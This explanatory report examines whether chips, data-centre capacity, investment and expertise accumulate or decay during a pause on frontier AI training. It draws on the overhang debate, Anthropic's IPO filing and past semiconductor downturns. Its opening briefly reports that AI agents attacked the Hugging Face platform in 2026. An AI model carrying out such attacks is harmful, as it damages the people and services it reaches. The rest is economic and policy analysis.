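# Whether Chip Supply, AI Investment and Talent Grow or Decay During a Pause on Frontier AI Training

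## What would a pause do to the capacity to train AI, and why is the answer disputed?

A pause on frontier AI training would temporarily stop the work that produces the most capable AI models. Frontier training includes the large runs in which a neural network adjusts its internal parameters to fit enormous quantities of data, and the many smaller experiments behind them. The idea of a pause became widely known in March 2023, when more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but the laboratories continued. Calls for restraint returned in 2026 after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for regulation to slow training, as Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*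 (2026) recounts.

Most of the argument over a pause concerns the danger of AI and the rivalry between states. A narrower question is what happens to the capacity to train models while its main use is off limits. Chips, data centres, money and expertise might accumulate, so that progress leaps when the pause ends. They might also run down, in which case the pause would set developers back by more than its own length.

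### What frontier training uses, and what a pause would forbid

The main input to AI training is compute, the amount of calculation available for AI work. It comes from AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells for data centres. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause agreement between two countries, includes data centres and their electricity in the same input. The chips are made in factories called fabs, which depend on a few specialised suppliers. Only the Dutch firm ASML, for example, sells the most advanced machines for printing circuits. The money is largely capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets, and much of it comes from hyperscalers, the cloud and internet companies that build data centres on a vast scale. Training also requires researchers and engineers,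 some of whose skill is tacit knowledge that nobody has fully written down.

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday (2026) estimate in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that training a model well beyond OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years.

Much of the dispute is about the other work those chips can do. Developers also use accelerators for safety research and for inference, which means running an already trained model to answer users or operate agents. A pause would have to stop more than the final training run. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count four activities as work on capabilities: experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training itself, and the inference that a company runs internally to support the other three. Their sample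 disclosure for an imaginary company assigns 64% of compute to this work and 19% to customers, but they made up these numbers to show the format.

The simplest rule for a full pause comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). Companies would have to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers and leave idle whatever they could not sell. This would still allow some progress, because companies could generate training data in advance and store it, and their engineers would go on making inference cheaper. A milder version in the same proposal reserves 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for improving models. Both versions leave existing chips in place but restrict how their owners may use them, which changes what another chip is worth to those owners.

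The stock of chips, sites, money and skilled people that could go to frontier training soon after a pause ends is its latent capacity.

### The overhang argument

The overhang argument claims that a pause would cause trouble when it ends, because unused computing capacity would have built up. Heninger (2023) explains the reasoning in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, then looks for precedents and finds none. Suppose that a policy stops all progress in AI capabilities everywhere for five years, while chip designers and fabs keep working. Each year a given budget buys more computation, and the chips already sold pile up in data centres. When the ban ends completely, developers can immediately train with far more compute than anybody has used before, and capabilities grow extremely fast or jump. The overhang is the gap, on the day the ban ends, between the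 training that the available compute would allow and the training that anybody has done.

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, estimated how much training runs could grow over a three-year pause. Three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last, would provide 64 times as much computation for the same money, and better algorithms would multiply that by another 64. If the amount the largest developers are willing to pay doubled every year, that would add a further factor of 8, making the first run after the pause effectively about 32,000 times larger than the last one before it.

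That figure is too high, even for a world with no pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) adopts an estimate that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. That is a 64-fold increase every three years, and it already includes both better chips and bigger budgets. The commenter attributes all of that growth to better chips and then multiplies by the growth in budgets again. The argument still holds with a smaller number, because if chips, algorithms and budgets all keep growing while the largest run stays frozen, the gap widens every month, whatever the true rates are.

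People worry about the gap because it could compress the most dangerous stretch of development into a short time. Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), gives three ways a pause could make catastrophe more likely, one of which is a higher chance of a "fast takeoff", where one or a few AI systems abruptly become much more capable. An older form of the worry was used to argue for speeding up. If the strongest AI is built early, while it still needs most of the world's computers to run, there will be no idle hardware for a later system to exploit. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), critics of the AI race recall that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used this reasoning in 2023 and then set about building far more computing hardware. That is a fair point about Altman, but it leaves open whether hardware would pile up during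 a pause. Their technical objection is stronger. When a training run finishes, the chips it used are free to run large numbers of copies of the new AI, so racing ahead also produces an overhang.

### The reply: a pause lowers demand for the inputs too

Every step in that chain depends on chips continuing to improve and arrive, which happens because customers buy them. This is RobertM's main point in *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, which he drafted in August 2023 and later posted on LessWrong. He sorts the inputs to AI progress into hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, which ranges from software tools for large training runs to having enough very able people in one place working on the same problem. He argues that a pause would lower demand for nearly all of these inputs, so he expects less research on better chips, less investment in producing them, fewer chips made,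 less AI research and fewer people entering the field than there would be without a pause.

RobertM also argues that some steps in development have to follow others, so a developer with a large stock of chips may still need nearly as long to work through the intervening stages as it would have without the pause. He says a sharp spike at the end would surprise him much less if the pause held back only one input while the rest continued as before, since a spike requires almost every bottleneck to clear at once.

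Projections of chip supply give him some support because they also depend on continued investment. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found it technically possible to train a model with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, and judged that chip production would probably not prevent scaling at current rates until then, "if investment is sustained". A pause might lead investors to spend less.

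Commenters under the post disputed its premise about chip demand. They noted that Nvidia also sells graphics cards for video games and that companies would keep buying accelerators to run existing models. They argued that a pause would most likely be a cap on the largest training runs, which would barely change chip orders. One agreed that RobertM's reasoning would hold for a thorough halt to AI research, but thought such a halt unrealistic and guessed that a ban on training only the largest models would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place. Another expected chip research to continue for several years on existing commitments alone.

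The two sides also interpret the 2023 chip shortage differently. RobertM took it as a sign that a sudden glut was unlikely, because a manufacturer that expands cautiously in a boom would presumably be even more cautious after losing its largest customers. His critics attributed it to limits on how fast anyone can build, or to a near-monopolist keeping prices high. If they are right, a pause would give supply time to catch up with demand. The shortage alone doesn't show which interpretation is correct. Later supporters of the reply cited plans to restart nuclear power stations for data centres as proof that AI demand increases the supply of its inputs. Those plans show supply responding to a rise in demand, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if demand fell, because power stations and fabs remain after the orders stop.

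The remaining disagreement is mostly over the factual questions of how much of the demand for accelerators comes from frontier training and how much other demand would grow to replace it. RobertM wrote as though frontier training's share were large and his critics wrote as though it were small, but neither side offered a measurement.

### Catching up with the old curve, or resuming at the old rate

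Knowing exactly how many chips there are would not settle how fast AI would improve after a pause. Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, describes two simple models. In the first, laboratories return to an underlying curve of progress as soon as they are allowed to, so progress stalls during a three-year pause and then rises steeply, with no lasting delay. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a three-year pause delays everything after it by three years. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but does not claim to know where.

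One way to approach the question is to ask how good a GPT-4-sized model trained in 2018 would have been. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute was the only thing missing, and catching up after a pause is plausible. If it would have been much worse, then methods and experience matter too, and those come from doing the work. Stein-Perlman leans towards the second answer, because a very large run goes better when the same team has done one a tenth of the size a year earlier. He also says that AI progress feeds itself, because better models speed up research, bring in revenue, attract investors, and help a company hire and keep researchers. A pause interrupts all of these, so a full return to the earlier trend is less likely than one would expect from the number of chips alone.

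Gan's paper on risk ceilings works through an example in which a developer partly catches up after a pause. He assumes that compute doubles every six months, including during a pause, and that research speed rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it. The model covers a final sprint from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts, which takes 18 months without a pause. If a 12-month pause comes at the start, the developer returns with four times the compute, works twice as fast as it would have at first, and finishes a little over five months late. If compute doesn't grow during the pause, the delay is the full twelve months. The entire saving therefore comes from the assumption that chips keep arriving, which Gan lists first among the analysis's limits.

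The assumption also matters for diplomacy. In Gan's model of a pause agreement, compute keeps growing, so a country that cheats in secret needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. That time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to under 6 after two years, and in his example the agreement stops being worth keeping after about 19 months. These figures are illustrative, and Gan took the inputs from a scenario or chose them himself. But if a pause slowed the growth of compute, the agreement would stay worth keeping for longer, and RobertM's reply would then bear on how long a treaty could last as well as on what happens when it ends.

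### Three ways to measure capacity

The answer is disputed partly because people measure different things. Absolute capacity is the total amount, such as the number of chips. Capacity relative to use compares that stock with the largest training run carried out so far, and the overhang is a measure of this kind. Capacity relative to the unpaused world compares the stock with what would have existed without a pause.

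In an invented example, the world has 100 units of accelerators, and the largest training run uses all of them. Without a pause, the stock doubles every year. With a pause, buyers still want chips for inference but buy fewer than before, so the stock grows by 25% a year.

| Years since the pause began | Stock without a pause | Stock with a pause | Paused stock as a multiple of the last big run | Paused stock as a share of the unpaused stock |
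|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 1 | 200 | 125 | 1.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 400 | 156 | 1.6 | 39% |
| 3 | 800 | 195 | 2.0 | 24% |

After three years the stock of chips has nearly doubled, but it is only about a quarter of the 800 it would have reached without the pause. If the ban ends then, the next training run can be twice the size of any before it, which is one year of growth at the old rate. If the stock goes back to doubling every year, it needs about two more years to reach 800, so the three-year pause has delayed the supply of chips by two years. That outcome lies between Stein-Perlman's two models.

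In the same example, if the stock neither grows nor shrinks during the pause, there is no overhang and the delay equals the length of the pause. If chips wear out faster than they are replaced, so that the stock shrinks by, for instance, 10% a year, only 73 units remain after three years and the delay is about three and a half years.

The commenter's factor of 32,000 compares the first run after a pause with the last one before it. RobertM mainly claims that capabilities would not "quickly and fully" return to where they would have been without the pause. Both could be right about the same pause, because they make different comparisons. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Heninger's post, who thought an overhang very likely, made this distinction by writing that "overhang does not mean catch up". A reader commenting on Belrose's essay described a mixed case, in which powerful AI arrives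 later but the final approach to it is shorter. The remaining disagreement is over speed, since RobertM also doubts that developers could use up a large overhang within months.

### Scope, expected length and credibility

How much the stock grows or shrinks depends on the pause, and the proposals differ enormously.

The effect depends partly on what the pause forbids. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) includes a relatively narrow measure, a halt on new training runs above 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Companies could still experiment and train smaller models, and chip orders might hardly change. A wider pause, like the AI Futures Project's rule, stops all work on frontier capabilities, so the chips would stay in use only if customers wanted enough inference. The "hardwired pause" that Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday support is wider still. It would end production of chips capable of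 training and replace them with inference-only chips, which run approved models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Latent capacity in chips would then fall by design as the older chips went out of service. But the fabs would still be running and could presumably go back to making chips for training.

The effect of a pause on training capacity depends on how long people expect it to last, because the inputs take years to build and people decide on them in advance. The 2023 letter asked for six months. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a US-China agreement, has a pause from 2035 to 2040, and the hardwired pause would last about ten years. A chipmaker with a half-built fab has little reason to react to a six-month pause. One of RobertM's critics doubted that a pause would reduce the number of people entering the field until it had lasted at least five years and the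 whole world expected it to continue. A six-month pause that governments renewed ten times would last five and a half years, but people would never have to plan for more than the next six months.

A pause is credible to the extent that chipmakers, investors and researchers believe governments will enforce it and end it when they said they would. Stein-Perlman lists ways a ceiling on training could end suddenly: it expires and nobody renews it, courts find it illegal, or a rival's advance alarms the government into repealing it. A company that expects any of these soon has good reason to keep ordering chips and to keep its research team, so a pause that few people believe in would tend to leave the largest overhang. If suppliers fully believe in a pause, they have reason to stop building for training altogether when it has no end date, but with a firm end date they know when to have the chips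 ready.

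## How much of the demand for AI chips comes from training frontier models?

Training and research take about two-thirds of the compute at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and serving paying customers takes about a quarter. Anthropic had to publish its accounts in October 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), the accounts gave the clearest view yet of how developers pay for the most advanced models.

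Paid use of its models accounted for 27% of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, according to a Hungarian market report, Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). The figure is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates the shares from the filing and estimates two amounts that Anthropic did not list separately.

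| Use of compute at Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers (at most) | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude (estimate, at most) | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

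The first row is Anthropic's cost of revenue, which is what it spends on running Claude for paying customers. It is an upper limit, presumably because it includes some costs other than compute. The third row is what remains after subtracting the other two, so it combines final training runs, experiments and running Claude for Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides compute among different kinds of work.

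Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives a larger figure of $9.7 billion for research and development computing and infrastructure in the same six months. That is more than the whole compute bill, so it is probably the entire research budget, including salaries. Anthropic's operating costs were about $17.0 billion, and subtracting the costs of serving customers and of sales and marketing leaves about $11.4 billion for research and administration together, which is consistent with a research budget of $9.7 billion.

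A pause's scope determines how much of the 66% it would free. The AI Futures Project's rule, under which companies may run models only for outside customers, would free nearly all of it. A cap on the largest training runs would stop only the final runs, and Anthropic could move the freed chips to experiments and smaller models. If the pause is broad, Anthropic's accounts support RobertM's view that frontier training makes up a large share of chip demand, but if it is narrow, his critics may still be right.

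### OpenAI and the cloud companies

OpenAI's 2025 accounts became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and that close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. These totals do not separate the cost of training from the cost of serving customers.

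The split is harder to define for hyperscalers. When Amazon rents chips to Anthropic, the same chips count as research in Anthropic's accounts and as sales in Amazon's. Hyperscalers also use accelerators for their own search, advertising and recommendation systems, and rent them to thousands of firms that will never train a frontier model. Frontier training must therefore use a smaller share of all accelerators than of Anthropic's. If, purely for illustration, half of all accelerators went to companies that divide their computing as Anthropic does, frontier training and research would use about a third of the total.

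### Which chips can switch from training to inference

Nearly every chip that can train a frontier model can also run one. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic already manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", including Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. A company that works this way could begin switching its training chips to serving customers on the first day of a pause.

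Moving chips from inference to training is harder than the reverse, mostly because of the network. A large training run splits one calculation among many thousands of chips, which must exchange results continually, so they need extremely fast connections and usually sit on one site or a few closely linked ones. Answering a user takes far fewer chips, often no more than fit in one rack. A data centre with ordinary connections between its racks can therefore serve customers well but be poorly suited to a large training run. Some companies also design chips specifically for inference, and these are less useful for training.

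A remote training campus can handle most inference, although much of its expensive network would go unused. The few hundredths of a second added by the distance hardly matter to someone waiting for a long answer. If a pause lasted long enough for companies to build new sites, they would presumably design them for inference, and the world could end the pause with more chips but fewer suited to the largest training runs.

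The line between training and inference is blurred because part of training is inference. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts a task many times and a program grades the attempts. Producing the attempts uses chips in much the same way as serving customers, so an inference site could do this work even if it could not host the rest of training.

### A pause that keeps the chips busy

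Because chips can switch easily between training and inference, a government could stop frontier training without shutting down data centres. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose its rule of 100% outside inference almost immediately and with little preparation. It regards the rule as a stopgap until regulators have a system that allows some training again. Companies would keep earning money from their existing models.

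Under the proposal, auditors with about as much access as a privileged employee would check that the work really was for outside customers. It also suggests that protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh. The auditors would have to look for disguised training. A company could pay another firm to generate training data and send back the best of it, or it could train on its own customers' conversations. Companies would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data.

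The milder version, with 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, would still be a big change for a company like Anthropic. Its paying customers would have to use about 2.6 times as much compute as they did in the first half of 2026, or about 2.1 times if free users count. The AI Futures Project assumes that some of the safety research would also improve capabilities, and treats the arrangement as equivalent to leaving 10% of compute for capabilities research. For Anthropic, that would be a cut from about 66% to 10%.

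A percentage rule weakens as total compute grows. Anthropic's compute bill nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If its compute kept quadrupling every year, a tenth of it would equal two-thirds of today's total after about 16 months. To address this, the proposal would have the government measure the models' capabilities and raise the minimums if progress was too fast.

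### How long inference would take to absorb the freed chips

Suppose a pause frees all the chips used for training and research, and the number of chips stays the same. Inference starts with a share *s* of the compute and grows by a factor of *g* each year. It fills all the chips after *t* years, when *s* × *g*^*t* = 1, so *t* = log(1/*s*) / log(*g*). If inference doubles each year, this takes about 1.3 years from a starting share of 40%, and about 1.9 years from 27%.

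Kahn notes that Anthropic's reported cost of serving customers rose by 135% in a year, to 2.35 times its earlier level, which is faster than doubling. The table shows how many years inference would take to fill all the chips at this rate and three others.

| Share of compute that inference has at the start | Doubles each year | Multiplies by 2.35 | Triples | Quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% (Anthropic's paying customers) | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
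| 34% (Anthropic's paying and free users) | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 67% (all accelerators, in the invented example above) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

These times are similar to how long one country could probably sustain a pause alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up about a year after the United States stopped. If Anthropic's paying customers began with 27% of the compute and their use grew by a factor of 2.35, they would use 63% of it after a year, and more than a third would still be idle.

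The calculation leaves out the chips that continue to arrive. If the stock multiplies by *h* each year, inference takes log(1/*s*) / log(*g*/*h*) years to fill it. With Anthropic's figures (*s* = 27%, *g* = 2.35), a stock that grows by 25% a year lengthens the wait from 1.5 years to about 2.1. If the stock grows as fast as inference or faster, inference never fills it. At Anthropic, before any pause, the cost of serving customers grew to 2.3 times its level a year earlier while the total compute bill grew to 3.8 times, so the customers' share fell from 44% to 27%.

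An amended Anthropic filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is about four times Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026. If a pause began now and the compute used to serve customers grew by a factor of 2.35, serving them would use only about a sixth of the compute covered by that year's payments. The comparison is rough because payments can fall due before or after the chips start work.

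However, inference may be growing faster than it was in the first half of the year. Anthropic could not meet all customer demand then, so customers would have used more than the 27% share they received. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, which turned an operating profit into a loss. Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds the capacity it arranged in advance. If even half of the $5 billion went to serving paying customers, serving them cost more in those three months than in the previous six. Short-term compute usually costs more per unit, so the number of chips would have grown less than the spending.

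### Would customers want that much inference?

The growth rates in the table come from a period when models were getting both better and cheaper. A pause would change both trends, and the effects could push growth in opposite directions.

Owners with idle chips would probably cut prices to attract customers. How much use would rise in response depends on the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 1.5, a 10% price cut raises use by about 17%, while at 0.5 it raises use by only about 5%. Anthropic would need its paying customers to use 3.7 times as much compute to fill all its chips at once. That would take a 58% price cut if the elasticity were constant at 1.5, or a 93% cut if it were constant at 0.5.

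Anthropic could afford a 58% price cut, which would leave 42 cents of each dollar it now earns to cover serving costs of about 15 cents. A 93% cut would leave 7 cents, and Anthropic would lose money on every request. On these numbers, the price stays above the cost of serving if the elasticity of demand is above about 0.7. The calculation is too favourable to Anthropic because it leaves out the fees paid to companies that resell Claude. In a pause that covered every developer, its rivals would also be cutting prices to fill their own idle chips.

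Unlike accepting a lower margin, making inference more efficient reduces the number of chips needed for each task. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If all of that came from using less compute, customers would have to run 67% more tasks to keep the same chips busy. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, they would run more than twice as many tasks and need 29% more chips, but with an elasticity of 0.5 they would need 22% fewer.

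Anthropic's bill for serving customers more than doubled over the past year even as it learned to serve them with less compute, so use has grown faster than efficiency. It is hard to say how much of this growth would survive a pause. Hindustan Times reports that the number of organisations spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from fewer than 1,000 to nearly 12,000. Some of them were probably adopting tools that already worked, and firms like them would keep doing so if models stopped improving. Others came because a new model could do something the last one could not.

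Anthropic gives some weight to the second reason. It lists Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, among the causes of a jump in its quarterly revenue growth from 48% to 132%, according to Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026). It also warns investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

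Anthropic's recent slowdown is good evidence of what happens to one company that stops training while others continue, but much weaker evidence about total demand for inference during a general pause. The company's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after growing by about 150% in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this mainly to a period in which Claude was weaker relative to its competitors, when many users disliked several of the new models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions problems with data retention and a possible summer lull. Customers who think Claude has fallen behind can switch to OpenAI, but they could not do that if a pause stopped every developer at once.

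During a pause, most of Anthropic's contracts would not let it stop paying for compute it no longer needed for research. It owes Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Its customers have made few commitments, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Világgazdaság argues that slower development could help Anthropic financially by making it more efficient and letting it concentrate on earning money from its existing models, but that would require it to cut its compute payments too.

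A pause would therefore affect new orders well before it affected deliveries. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, so during a one-year pause it would mostly receive chips ordered before it began. The large contract it could end most quickly is with SpaceXAI, for up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia GPUs. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Cancelling would reduce Anthropic's bill, but SpaceXAI would still have the chips and would need another use for them.

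## Did chipmakers stop building factories in past downturns?

Chipmakers have mostly kept building through bad years, though more slowly. In each of the four downturns since 2000, companies bought fewer machines and delayed some new factories, but world chipmaking capacity shrank in only two. These downturns are the closest precedent for what would happen to factories if a pause cut orders for accelerators.

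### The shell and the tools

A fab turns wafers, thin discs of silicon, into chips through hundreds of steps that add layers of material, print patterns on them with light and etch away everything outside the pattern. A company builds a fab in two stages. Contractors first put up the shell, which contains a clean room with filtered air and supplies of power, gases and very pure water. The company then fills the shell with tools, the machines that carry out the steps.

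The tools in a fab cost far more than the building. SEMI (2019), the trade association for companies that supply chipmakers, expected the industry to spend $57 billion on fab equipment and $15 billion on construction in 2019, so tools would make up about four-fifths of the total. The share for a single new fab is probably a little lower, because the $57 billion includes new tools for existing fabs.

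A new fab takes three years or more from groundbreaking to full production, so a chipmaker has to guess what customers will want several years ahead. Building the shell can be quick. SEMI expected companies that started construction in 2019 to begin moving in tools as early as the first half of 2020. Installing the tools and getting them to produce mostly working chips takes much longer. Intel broke ground on two fabs in Arizona, a $20 billion project, in September 2021 and planned to have them fully running in 2024, but the first one started production only in 2025.

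Companies tend to stop building a fab before the tools arrive or not at all, because of how the cost is split between the building and the tools. Suppose a fab costs $10 billion, with $2 billion for the shell and $8 billion for the tools. A company that stops when the shell is ready has spent a fifth of the money, and the empty building can take a later generation of tools. A company that stops with three-quarters of the tools in place has spent $8 billion and may have nothing to sell, because every wafer has to go through every step. Its tools also lose value as newer ones come out. Spending the last $2 billion would get it the output of the whole fab, so it will usually finish. Companies can also equip a large fab in stages and run the first part.

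A working fab stays open for a similar reason. Its owner has already paid most of the cost, so running it is better than closing it as long as chip prices cover materials, power and staff.

### Four downturns compared

This table is based on chip sales compiled by World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), an industry body, and equipment sales compiled by SEMI. Each fall is measured from the peak year to the lowest year, and the last two columns show the number of years from the peak until annual sales first exceeded it.

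| Downturn | World chip sales | Equipment sales | Installed capacity | Years for chip sales to recover | Years for equipment sales to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | −32% | −41% | Shrank in 2002, for the first time ever | 4 | 17 |
| 2008–09 | −11% | −63% | −6% in 2009 | 3 | 4 |
| 2019 | −12% | −7% | Grew by about 3% to 11%, depending on the type of chip | 3 | 2 |
| 2022–23 | −8% | −1% | +5.5% in 2023 | 2 | 2 |

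The 2001 downturn was the deepest, and forecasters underestimated it. In June 2001, four of them expected chip sales to fall by between 12% and 17% from $204 billion in 2000, according to The Register's *Chip sales to fall 14% in 2001* (2001). Sales fell to $139 billion, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2024 Factbook* (2024). Equipment sales fell from $47.7 billion to $28.1 billion (Semiconductor Digest, 2002).

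Most of the idle capacity of 2001 survived until customers needed it again. Fabs used 64% of their capacity in the third quarter of 2001 and more than 95% in the second quarter of 2004, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Fab utilization reaches four-year high in 2Q*. Equipment sales took much longer to recover. They were $36.5 billion in 2015 (SEMI, 2016), well below the peak of 2000, even though the industry was selling far more chips by then. The boom of 2000 was therefore a poor guide to how many tools chipmakers needed, and the same may be true of today's boom.

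The 2008–09 downturn was much milder for chip sales and much worse for toolmakers. Chip sales fell from $255.6 billion in 2007 (AFP, *First drop in semiconductor sales since 2001*, 2009) to $226.3 billion in 2009 (Semiconductor Industry Association, *Global Chip Sales Decline In 2009*, 2010). Equipment sales fell by 31% in 2008 (Silicon Semiconductor, *31% slide for equipment*) and by another 46% in 2009.

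Equipment sales swing more than chip sales because chipmakers buy tools mainly to expand or upgrade. Suppose a company has 100 tools, replaces 5 of them every year and expects demand to grow by 10%. It buys 15 tools. If demand stays flat instead, it buys 5, so its orders fall by two-thirds even though its fabs are as busy as before. If demand falls by 5%, it buys none.

Chipmakers also closed 27 large fabs in 2009, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMI sees positive growth for CapEX* (2010). Only one was a state-of-the-art fab using 300 mm wafers. Eleven used 200 mm wafers, an older size with less than half the area. IC Insights' *Wafer Capacity Forecast to Climb 8.7% as 10 New Fabs Enter Production* (2022) attributes the 6% fall in capacity partly to the loss of 200 mm lines and partly to capex cuts of 29% in 2008 and 40% in 2009. The industry mostly lost its oldest capacity, which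 matters least to developers of frontier models.

Worldwide equipment sales barely changed in 2019 and 2023 because some regions spent more while others cut back. In 2019, sales to South Korea, which specialises in memory chips, fell by 44%, while sales to Taiwan rose by 68% (SEMI, 2020). In 2023, sales to Taiwan fell by 27% and sales to China rose by 29% (SEMI, 2024). Companies also kept building factories, and SEMI expected them to have started 15 new fab projects, worth a total of $38 billion, by the end of 2019.

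### Companies that spent and companies that stopped

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips for other companies to sell, has twice spent heavily while its factories were underused. In the third quarter of 2001, its sales were down 43% and it used only 41% of its capacity, compared with 107% (above its official limit) a year earlier. It still kept its capital spending for the year at $2.2 billion and put more than half of that into factories for 300 mm wafers, according to Semiconductor Digest.

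TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, returned as chief executive in June 2009, during the next downturn. He more than doubled capital spending, from about $2.7 billion in 2009 to about $5.9 billion in 2010, because he expected smartphones to need many more advanced chips. Sales of chipmaking equipment to Taiwan fell by only 13% in 2009, while the world total fell by 46%, according to Circuits Assembly. In 2010 they rose by 157% to $11.2 billion, the most of any region, according to SEMI (2011). Other Taiwanese companies account for some of those sales, but the figures are consistent with TSMC's increased spending.

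Samsung, the South Korean company that was the largest maker of memory chips for most of this period, also has a reputation for investing during downturns. Memory chips from different companies are nearly interchangeable, so prices collapse when supply exceeds demand, and weaker companies run out of money. The German memory maker Qimonda filed for insolvency in January 2009, closed its American manufacturing and cut capacity at its Dresden fab by 75%, according to Silicon Semiconductor. A rival with enough cash could invest and take Qimonda's customers. Sales of chipmaking equipment to South Korea more than tripled in 2010, from $2.6 billion to $8.3 billion.

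Samsung's reputation for investing through downturns is only partly deserved. Equipment sales fell by double digits in every region in 2009, including South Korea. South Korean sales fell 44% in 2019, which would hardly have been possible if Samsung had kept buying as before. The clearest example of Samsung investing through a downturn is 2023, when its chip division lost about 15 trillion won but the company kept total capex at about 53 trillion won, the same as in 2022.

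The other big memory makers cut back sharply in 2023. Memory sales fell by 29% that year, according to the Factbook. Gartner (2024), a research firm, called it one of the worst declines in the memory market's history. South Korea's SK Hynix planned to cut its investment by more than half, and the American company Micron by about 40%. SEMI (2024) estimated that capacity for DRAM, the working memory of computers, grew by 2% in 2023, and that capacity for 3D NAND, which stores data, did not grow.

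SK Hynix cut spending on other products but kept investing in high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of DRAM chips that sit next to an AI accelerator and feed it data. It expected demand for this memory to grow even while customers for phones and computers were buying less. In a pause on frontier training, companies could cut high-bandwidth memory first.

Intel left Fab 42 in Arizona empty for years. It began construction in 2011 and finished in late 2013, but did not open the fab because sales were slow, according to the City of Chandler's *Semiconductor Industry Investment Timeline in Chandler*. Tom's Hardware reports that the building already had heating and air conditioning when Intel decided in early 2014 not to install the tools. World chip sales were growing at the time, so the problem was demand for Intel's own chips. In 2017 Intel announced it would spend $7 billion to complete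 the fab, which became fully operational in 2020.

Intel planned Fab 42 for one generation of technology, announced it again for a later one and equipped it for a third, so the empty shell remained useful as plans changed. But the fab took more than three and a half years to go from the second announcement to full operation, longer than Intel planned to take to build its newer Arizona fabs from bare ground. Intel's trouble with its manufacturing technology in those years probably explains some of that time, but an empty shell would still not help much at the end of a one-year pause.

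Intel has also delayed one larger project, in Ohio, and cancelled another, in Magdeburg, Germany. It announced both in early 2022. The Ohio fabs were to receive an initial investment of more than $20 billion and start production in 2025, and the planned investment in Magdeburg later grew to more than €30 billion. Intel (2023) still listed Ohio and Germany in its expansion plans in October 2023. In February 2025 it postponed completion of the first Ohio fab to 2030, and in July 2025 it cancelled Magdeburg and slowed Ohio further. Intel was losing money and had too few outside customers to fill the new fabs.

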